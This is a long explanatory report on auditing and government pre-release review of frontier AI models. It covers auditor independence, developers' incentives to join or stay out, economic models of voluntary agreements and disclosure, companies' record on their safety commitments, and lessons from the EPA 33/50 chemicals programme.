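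Assigning auditors at random stops a company from choosing a lenient one. It works only if there are enough qualified auditors, and a developer may object to opening its records to a firm it did not choose. Even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell the company consulting services or its staff hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry.

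With pooled funding, a company's money still pays for audits, but an auditor doesn't lose its fee by giving that company bad news. Brundage has suggested a simpler rule for the whole market, that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI goes further and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although it accepts free use of models from six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took no payment for its test of Gemini. A small research institute can work this way, but regular audits of every large developer will need a steadier source of money. The weakness of the clearinghouse's fee is that joining is voluntary, so a company that wants a lenient auditor can stay out and hire one unless customers or the government give it a reason to join.

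An accredited auditor risks losing its accreditation as well as its client. Brundage and colleagues want a body, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work. Certification could also give a company legal protection, which would make the certifier's quality matter even more.

Even with these measures, outsiders can't judge an audit if the report stays private. In the Gemini test, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public learned how the method worked but not how the model scored. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A public report should at least state the audit's scope, the auditor's access and the level of assurance, because readers are much harder to mislead when they know what the auditor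 was not allowed to examine. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

Even an auditor with no financial tie to the company depends on it for access. METR's agreed scope at OpenAI excluded the training run, and a different funder would not by itself have changed that. An independent auditor therefore needs the right to follow evidence beyond the original scope, or at least to say publicly that the company refused to allow it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

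### The case for private auditors

The main argument for using private firms despite these problems is that frontier models change quickly and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand them. CAISI, for example, has a small budget and rapid turnover of directors. Private firms can pay higher salaries, expand faster and revise their methods without waiting for an official procedure. They can also work for several developers and apply what they learn from one to another, as far as confidentiality allows.

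A company may also give a private auditor access that it would hesitate to give officials. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in June after officials learned of a weakness, so a developer might be more candid with an auditor who has no power to do that. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and let hired security testers attack their networks. Private auditing also spreads power, because the officials who can punish a developer are not the only people who can say whether its systems are safe.

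The same features have drawbacks. An auditor who can't order a company to do anything depends on the board to act on the findings. Private firms may also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge the worst cyber and weapons risks, which is one reason Microsoft wants government testing as well. And the public may read too much into an audit. Accountants have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, though the auditor has promised much less.

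Brundage and colleagues favour private auditing but consider a purely private system inadequate. They want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and to punish negligent or misleading audits. Under the American arrangement, companies may instead help to write the standards as well as hire the auditors who check compliance. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

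## Why do companies take part or stay out?

Within three days of President Trump signing the June 2026 order, OpenAI said it would take part, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Officials did not finish the procedure until August, so the company agreed before the terms were written. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's operations in individual countries, justified the decision on principle, saying it was "quite right that democratic governments have a big role to play" in how the technology is used (Quartz, 2026). The company also had commercial and political reasons to join, and most of them apply to its competitors too.

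### What a developer gains

Government testers have classified knowledge that a developer can't get from a private firm. A good private security firm might have found the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it could not have told OpenAI how a model compared with the secret hacking threshold.

Taking part can also improve a company's reputation. While OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right" (Malik, 2026, *As OpenAI Heads For IPO, Sam Altman Says Trump's AI Safety Order*). Investors have reason to care whether a company gets on with the government that could restrict its main product. But because officials don't publish their findings, a developer gets credit for joining even if its model did badly.

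Government business is another incentive. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warned clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. This is a forecast, and they cite no company that has lost a contract by staying out. The disadvantage would matter far more to a developer that sells to the Pentagon than to one with no government customers.

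Private customers may have a similar effect. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that large companies already prefer suppliers that can show disciplined testing. He thought even a voluntary federal review could steer their spending towards developers with slower, more predictable releases. An insurer that covers a hospital against failures of an AI system bears part of the loss, so it could also charge less when the underlying model has passed outside tests. For now, the US review gives customers and insurers little to use because it produces no certificate or published score.

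Companies that join early can influence the rules, and a developer that stayed out would have to accept a procedure its competitors had helped write. *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Altman was due at the White House for talks with officials the day after the signing, and that he planned separate meetings with House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, it said in a statement reprinted by The National (2026) that it was working with the administration on the review framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It was then among the companies that saw a draft of the framework.

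The last incentive is fear of stricter regulation. In a note to clients, the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues say the reaction of both parties in Congress suggests that the review may be only a first step in federal oversight. A company that expects a law may join now, hoping to prevent it or to persuade legislators that a light procedure is enough.

### What a developer risks

The most obvious drawback of taking part is delay. Levi and colleagues advise developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans, and customers to prepare for possible delays. A month's delay matters most when competing models are similarly capable. In April 2026 the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were less than three points apart on UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, so a customer unwilling to wait for one could have bought the other.

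The delay hurts a developer more if a competitor stays out. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day and only one enters the review. The other can sign up customers for a month or more while the first waits, without breaking any rule.

Sharing an unreleased model also puts trade secrets at risk, because each extra person with access adds some chance of a leak, even with the protections the order requires. Company staff may need security clearances to work with classified tests.

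A bad test result can create legal trouble for a developer. Suppose testers warn a developer that its model can write working attack code, the developer then releases the model, and a criminal uses it. A victim who sues could cite the warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A developer that had declined the test would have no such warning on file, although a jury might think worse of a company that preferred not to know. Officials may also act on what they learn, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted two Anthropic models in June. For these reasons, some proposals would give participants a safe harbour.

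The drawbacks of taking part depend partly on who sees the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside assessors inside AI companies, notes that developers may be more willing to host a review if its existence stays secret. But then outsiders can't judge the work, and the company faces no public pressure to fix what the assessors found. The paper describes a compromise in which the developer can block publication of the findings but must disclose the assessment's purpose and dates.

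### How the threat of a law affects a voluntary deal

Economists who study pollution have a simple model of the fear of worse rules. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary agreement while a legislature waits in the background. If the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a mandate or may do nothing. The firm accepts if

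V ≤ p × M

where V is the cost of the voluntary agreement, M is the firm's cost under a mandate, and p is the chance that a mandate comes if it refuses. The right-hand side is the cost the firm should expect from refusing.

Suppose a developer would have to pay $50 million to comply with a mandatory testing law. If it puts the chance of such a law at 30%, it will accept a voluntary scheme that costs up to $15 million. If the chance falls to 10%, its limit falls to $5 million. If the only cost is delay, at $500,000 a day, the developer would accept a 30-day review in the first case but only a 10-day review in the second, although the danger from its model is the same.

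The regulator also has a limit, because it will turn down an agreement that does less good than it could expect from holding out for a law that may never pass. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, SRCC's teaching notes on this type of model, explains that there is usually room for a deal between the two limits because a company that can choose its own methods should be able to comply more cheaply. A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), found that with a single firm some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that the agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. When the threat of a law is small, the regulator and the company can both be content with a scheme that requires very little, so universal participation is weak evidence that a scheme is demanding.

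In the model, an agreement removes the threat of a mandate. Developers have no such assurance under the June 2026 order, because Congress can pass a law however many of them take part. If joining only reduces the chance of a mandate from 0.3 to 0.2, it saves the developer an expected $5 million, which is the most the developer should pay to join for this reason alone.

The 1998 model also treats p as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise p by working harder to persuade the legislature, and the firm acts first. If the firm has already cleaned up a little, the regulator has less to gain from a law, so it makes less effort and p falls.

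In the AI example, the developer might first spend $4 million on safety measures of its own choosing, and this might lower the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2. If it then refused an agreement, its expected total cost would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 4, or $13.2 million. Acting early therefore weakens the eventual agreement, because the most the developer would agree to spend falls from $15 million to $13.2 million, including the $4 million already spent.

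Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early action makes society worse off when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off when its only option is to seek a law. The result also depends on the regulator being able to influence p. Published safety frameworks and the White House accord could weaken the case for legislation in this way, or strengthen it by showing legislators that the measures are affordable.

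Frontier developers in the United States also face the threat of direct action by the Commerce Department, which the pollution models leave out. The department has shown that it can restrict a single company's models within hours, while Congress may be slow to act. A developer that thinks refusing a review would provoke officials may accept a burdensome one even if it expects no new law.

### Why a threat to a whole industry invites free-riding

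A law would bind every developer, including those that had volunteered for screening. If enough companies volunteer that Congress doesn't act, a company that stayed out also avoids the law and spends nothing on screening. Economists call this free-riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate it with two identical polluting firms.

Two firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants the total to fall from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If both volunteer, each cuts 2 units. If only one volunteers, it has to cut all 4 units, which costs more than twice as much because each further cut is harder than the last.

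| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

If firm A expects B to join, it does better by staying out, because it earns $100 instead of $96. If it expects B to stay out, it does better by joining, because it earns $84 instead of the $64 it would earn under the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts and the other profits from them. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than if the firms had shared the cuts.

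A stricter target makes cooperation more fragile. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12 units, a firm that makes the whole cut alone earns $36, the same as under the tax. It therefore no longer gains by volunteering alone, and there is a second stable outcome in which neither firm joins. With more than two firms, Dawson and Segerson generally find that some join, others free-ride, and the industry meets the target.

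That last result is less reassuring for AI than for pollution. One factory's extra cuts make up for another's emissions, because the regulator cares about the total. Careful testing of one company's model does not make a competitor's untested model safer, and a single model that can break into hospital networks could do great harm even if every other developer had joined.

Officials can discourage free-riding by threatening each company separately. A developer that expects to lose its own contracts or export rights if it refuses screening can't rely on other companies' participation to protect it. Separate threats also give officials more room for favouritism, which an industry-wide law would limit.

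### When silence counts as bad news

Developers may also disclose test results without a threat from the government. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers treat silence as bad news, nearly every seller will reveal the quality of its product. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this the "unraveling result".

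Suppose three AI companies each know how safe their own model is. If a buyer knew this too, they would pay $90 for the first company's model, $60 for the second's and $30 for the third's. But the buyer knows only that these three levels of safety exist, not which company's model has which.

1. If nobody publishes a test result, the buyer offers each company the average, $60.
2. The first company publishes, because it can then charge $90.
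3. The buyer now knows that the two silent companies are worth $60 and $30, and offers each of them $45. The second company publishes, because $60 is better.
4. Only the third company is still silent, so the buyer knows its model is worth $30. It gains nothing by hiding.

This depends on strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, each company must know its own quality, and buyers must be able to verify the results. Buyers must also agree on what quality is, know the range of models on the market, and draw the right conclusion when a company publishes nothing. If this worked for frontier models, governments would hardly need to require disclosure.

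A modest cost is enough to stop the process. If publishing costs each company $20, the first still publishes, because it keeps $70, more than the $60 it would get by staying silent. The second would keep $40, less than the $45 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish and the buyer can't tell it from the third. For a frontier developer, the $20 stands for burdens such as delay, staff time and the chance that a competitor or attacker learns something useful.

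Buyers also tend to be too trusting when a company discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants who were meant to receive the information were not suspicious enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Most organisations get little such feedback, because they choose an AI supplier only occasionally and rarely find out what an unpublished test would have shown.

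CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that silence is often the safer choice when a company doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. If a developer publishes results on hacking ability, for example, a security firm may want to buy the model that is best at finding flaws, while an official may see the same score as a reason to restrict it.

Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, which are all reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking even though some brands are less harmful than others. An AI developer with the safest model on the market might hesitate to publish a finding that would make customers wary of every model, including its own.

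The secrecy of the US review removes another condition, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is hiding a bad result or has none. The compromise in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would partly fix this by requiring a company to announce that an assessment took place. Its customers could then ask why it never published the findings.

Compulsory disclosure also has problems. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company that must publish all its findings may run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer could similarly avoid tests it expected to go badly. If a rule covers only one aspect of quality, companies may improve that and neglect the rest. For example, a requirement to publish only the results of hacking tests could lead developers to work less on biological safeguards.

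### Game-theoretic models of AI safety rules

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers compete to dominate a field and can take risks to get there. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread. In this model, punishing every developer that takes risks can leave society worse off. Results are better when developers can choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and their peers or an institution punish only those that sign and then break it. This arrangement helped in every short-race scenario in the paper.

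The White House accord includes a voluntary promise but no punishment for breaking it, so the paper offers it little support. The paper's model also requires someone, such as an outside auditor, to detect a broken promise.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) also models users, who deal with a developer repeatedly and can either pay to check its behaviour or trust it and check less. The model has three lasting outcomes: developers offer unsafe AI and nobody adopts it, unsafe AI spreads widely, or safe AI spreads widely. Neither regulation alone nor blind trust reliably prevents the first two. The paper favours transparency, low-cost monitoring and meaningful penalties. By this reasoning, a government test does more good if its results reach users, because few of them could afford to repeat it.

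Customers' ability to compare companies is also central to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with data-protection law. It describes two stable outcomes for self-regulation. All firms behave well if customers can tell good firms from bad ones, because none wants to lose business. Otherwise, all behave badly, because none gains by spending more to behave well. In this model, a law removes the bad outcome by making it cheaper to comply than to defy the law. The paper recommends enforcing the law first against the most visible firms, which others then imitate.

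A law can also be too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for a general-purpose developer and for the specialist companies that adapt its technology. In this model, a low minimum can make matters worse. So even a voluntary scheme that does poorly may be better than a badly designed mandate.

These results depend on payoffs the researchers chose, and they are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting what a particular company will do. The assumption that companies imitate one another is plausible for thousands of similar firms, but less so for a handful of frontier developers whose chief executives negotiate with the White House in person.

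### OpenAI's acceptance of the review

OpenAI agreed to take part a week before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, so those restrictions can't explain its decision. Fear of a future law might explain it, but so might several other motives. Joining probably took little extra work, because the company already gave CAISI access to its models under a separate agreement. Joining early also gave it a say in an unwritten procedure, and it was seeking investors at the time. Any of these motives could have been enough, and OpenAI's public statements don't show which mattered most.

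OpenAI still spoke well of the review after going through it. On 2 September, the day before GPT-6 Astra came out, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, because his interviewer on stage was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the restrictions on Anthropic. The release is stronger evidence than his praise. OpenAI submitted its most capable model for review and still released it the next day, so any delay to that model, at least, was one the company could tolerate.

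OpenAI's decision is a poor guide to what a smaller developer would do. A company with a Washington office, staff with security clearances and a strong cash flow can delay a release for a month while its model is reviewed. A start-up might need to release its model that month to raise its next round of funding, and it would have much less influence over the review procedure.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

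Officials have reportedly exempted open-weight models from the review, so their developers have little to decide for now. Without the exemption, many would still have less reason to join than OpenAI did. A developer that gives its model away has fewer sales to protect, and even if it declines a test, UK AISI and anyone else can download the model and examine it from the day of release.

To take part, a Chinese developer would have to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and it could expect no federal contracts and no say in the rules in return. Congress can't stop it from training a model in China or publishing the weights there, but could pass a law restricting the model's use in the United States. If the developer's American business is small, that law might cost it only $5 million. Even if the law had a 0.3 chance of passing, the developer would pay no more than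 $1.5 million to avoid it, which is unlikely to cover the risk of exposing its best work to a rival state.

Developers that stay out also affect how much the others gain by taking part. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, argues that defenders' head start lasts only while attackers are limited to an older generation of models. The gap of four to seven months that UK AISI estimated in July leaves time for a 30-day government review and a period of early access for trusted partners. If an equally capable open-weight model came out during the review, attackers could have it before the trusted partners received the reviewed model.

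## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Joining a voluntary scheme places little burden on a developer if it can ignore the terms. The largest developers have done much of what they promised in 2023 and 2024, but several have published safety reports late or weakened their own policies, and at least two missed a deadline. For many other promises, outsiders have too little information to judge.

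### The 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the 2023 commitments: seven in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming) and whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

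The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, apparently because Palantir counts as zero in the first figure and as a full score in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Only eight companies had published evidence of external red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government.

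A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could keep most of the others in private and still score badly. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment to protect weights doesn't fit them well.

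The scores can also overstate compliance. Watermarking, the labelling of AI-made sound and images, had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate sound or images got full marks automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. True compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed how companies behaved. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had to do that anyway to sell the models.

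### The Seoul deadline and the 2026 safety index

Sixteen companies, many of them the same, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set limits on the most severe risks and explain how they would stay within them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

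This promise is easier to check than most because it called for a document by a set date. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least part of it. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute looked at nine leading developers in its index of July 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul.

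| Company | Overall grade | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

Mistral and Z.ai were therefore almost 16 months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The grades cover much more than the Seoul promises. Seven outside experts judged the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded against their own view of good practice, so a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports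 were true, and it could not assess how well the companies protected their model weights.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to a low grade for safeguards, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since open-weight developers can write one as easily as other developers. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its experts share those concerns. A different panel might have graded more generously, but the same two frameworks would still have been missing.

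### Did companies promise UK AISI early access?

The Bletchley Park agreement of November 2023, as the UK government recorded it, did not oblige any company to hand over a model. But in a separate summary, the government said that countries and developers had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before their release. According to UKAuthority, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, also took the agreement to mean that developers would submit new models to the institute.

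In 2024 Politico reported that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Clark's committee said in May that it was "concerned". Computer Weekly reported that the committee asked the government to list the models UK AISI had tested before release, and to say whether any developer had refused to make changes the testers asked for. The committee also said that refusing access would breach the reported agreement, and asked the government to name any developer that had done so.

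The government elected that July named nobody. It replied that many details of the institute's work were commercially sensitive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Another law firm, Wiggin, said officials were still trying to secure agreements with developers for testing before and after release. The government was still negotiating for access that the previous government had presented as agreed at Bletchley. Most likely, companies had agreed to access in principle and left the terms for later, which made a breach almost impossible to prove.

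Access then improved, and by October 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, some only after release, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic about Mythos (Westminster Brief). That engagement may not have included testing, and the government won't give details. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was asked in January whether the institute had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release, and replied that the government did not give "a running commentary".

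Four months after the minister's assurance, UK AISI's access was in doubt again. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release by 10 November, so OpenAI's reported refusal was either brief or limited to certain models.

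Refusals matter a good deal in Britain because ministers rely on early testing in place of a licensing law. In February 2026 a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights put it to Narayan that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines. According to the uncorrected transcript (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026), he answered that regulators enforce the law after release and that UK AISI assesses models beforehand. Those assessments depend on the companies' consent.

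There is no clear public case from 2026 of a company releasing a model before an agreed test had finished. Outsiders might not recognise one, because the agreements are private. For example, UK AISI completed its supply-chain study of GPT-6 Astra after the model's release, but there is no public sign that OpenAI had agreed to wait for it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. This left a risky period unexamined but did not break the 2023 promise, which was about testing before public release.

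### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke Google's 2023 promise to publish reports on major new models. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had run safety tests. She said the model card would follow when the model left the experimental stage. By the time she spoke, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

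Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, which described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked Google to name the outside testers for each model and say when they tested it.

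Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that testers including UK AISI had checked the model. But it told TIME it had given the model to UK AISI only after the March release. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google can defend the delay because the Seoul commitments set no date for reporting on each model. Its position on outside testing is weaker, because signatories had promised to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part. Google did so for this model only after five months and a complaint from Parliament. Calling the release experimental is also a poor excuse, because hundreds of millions of people could use it.

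Other developers had published safety reports late or not at all. TIME reported that OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which came out in July. OpenAI decided not to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan).

Google appears to have changed its practice on early access since then. According to the parliamentary question that Narayan declined to answer in January 2026, Google gave UK AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release.

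### Why a broken promise is hard to prove

Vague wording is the most common problem. The 2023 signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that involved. Wang and colleagues' two sets of scores matched on 363 of the 480 judgements, about three-quarters, and ambiguous wording was a main cause of the differences. Companies tend to interpret unclear promises in their own favour. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, though it had not said whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

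Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress after six months, for example. The White House accord now has some dates, starting on 31 December 2026, but nobody has to publish the audits.

Even a precise promise is hard to check if the results are private. ABC News reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and CBS News reported that the White House has kept its review framework secret. Outsiders therefore have no list of steps they could use to check whether a developer skipped part of the American review.

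A company can also change its promise. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to change their approaches as long as they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One of the institute's experts said this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, and that some of the companies cited competitors' behaviour.

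The argument for such a condition is that a developer that pauses alone loses customers and researchers while less careful competitors build equally dangerous models. This is plausible, but the companies could have made the same argument when they made their original promises, and a pledge to pause alone was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a joint pause. They would stop only if several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time and on identical terms that all of them could verify.

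A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't sufficiently reduce. But each company sets its own limits under the Seoul commitments, so it can change a limit before a model reaches it. Anyone who then checks the company against its current policy will find it compliant.

### When a promise becomes legally enforceable

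Breaking the 2023 or Seoul commitments carries no legal penalty, but American law can still punish a company for misleading customers, investors or the government about them. For example, a developer could be penalized if it announced that outside experts test all its models for two weeks before release, then released a model that no outsider had tested.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue under the federal law against deceptive practices, and most state attorneys general could sue under similar state laws. They would generally have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choices. The FTC has long brought such cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A false description of current practice, like the one in this example, is easier to challenge than a sincere plan that the company later dropped.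 The case is also stronger if the developer repeated the claim in its advertising, because customers may never have read a promise made to the White House.

Investors could sue a developer under securities law over a false statement if the developer knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and they lost money as a result. The statement would also have to matter to a reasonable investor. Courts usually dismiss suits over general assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously. The risk grows when a developer sells shares to the public, because more people can sue and the company must disclose more about its business.

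A contract gives the other party a more direct remedy. If the developer had promised two weeks of testing in a contract with a hospital, the hospital could sue for breach, though members of the public usually could not. A developer that knowingly made a false claim of compliance to get paid under a federal contract could face much heavier penalties under the False Claims Act. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in 2024 were not binding in this way.

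The government can sometimes enforce a promise without suing. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. State transparency laws also make some voluntary disclosures mandatory.

Lawyers have begun to warn clients about these risks. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published by the law firm WilmerHale on 17 November 2026, advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure that any commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and the firm expected them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how developers test models before release. A subpoena could produce the private records that scorecards lack, such as internal emails showing that a company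 had skipped testing some models despite telling the White House that it tested them all.

The same advice could make future promises less useful. An attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise of two weeks of outside testing, but a developer that promises only to "support responsible testing" takes almost no legal risk.

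## What have voluntary schemes achieved in other industries?

The AI industry's voluntary schemes date only from 2023, but food companies, chemical makers and nuclear operators have much longer records of accepting checks or targets that no law required. Researchers have tried to measure what followed in each industry.

The results are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. A scheme that has done nothing can look successful if the companies that join were already improving, and a useful scheme can look like a failure if companies with poor records join to repair their image. Economists call this selection bias, and an American programme on toxic chemicals shows how much it matters.

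### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed for national cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988 levels. Each company set its own target. The EPA offered certificates and good publicity, and did not penalise companies that refused, dropped out or fell short. Companies had to report their releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they joined.

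According to the agency's final record (EPA, 1999), 1,294 companies joined the programme. They were 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure, 186 missed their targets. Between 1988 and 1995, participants cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%.

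The programme may not account for all of that difference of 24 percentage points. The first invitations went out in March 1991, so the EPA's figures for 1990 show what the companies were doing before they were invited. The yearly rates below are calculated from those figures.

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 935 | 562 |
| Releases in 1990 (million pounds) | 743 | 522 |
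| Releases in 1995 (million pounds) | 338 | 335 |
| Average yearly fall, 1988–1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average yearly fall, 1990–1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

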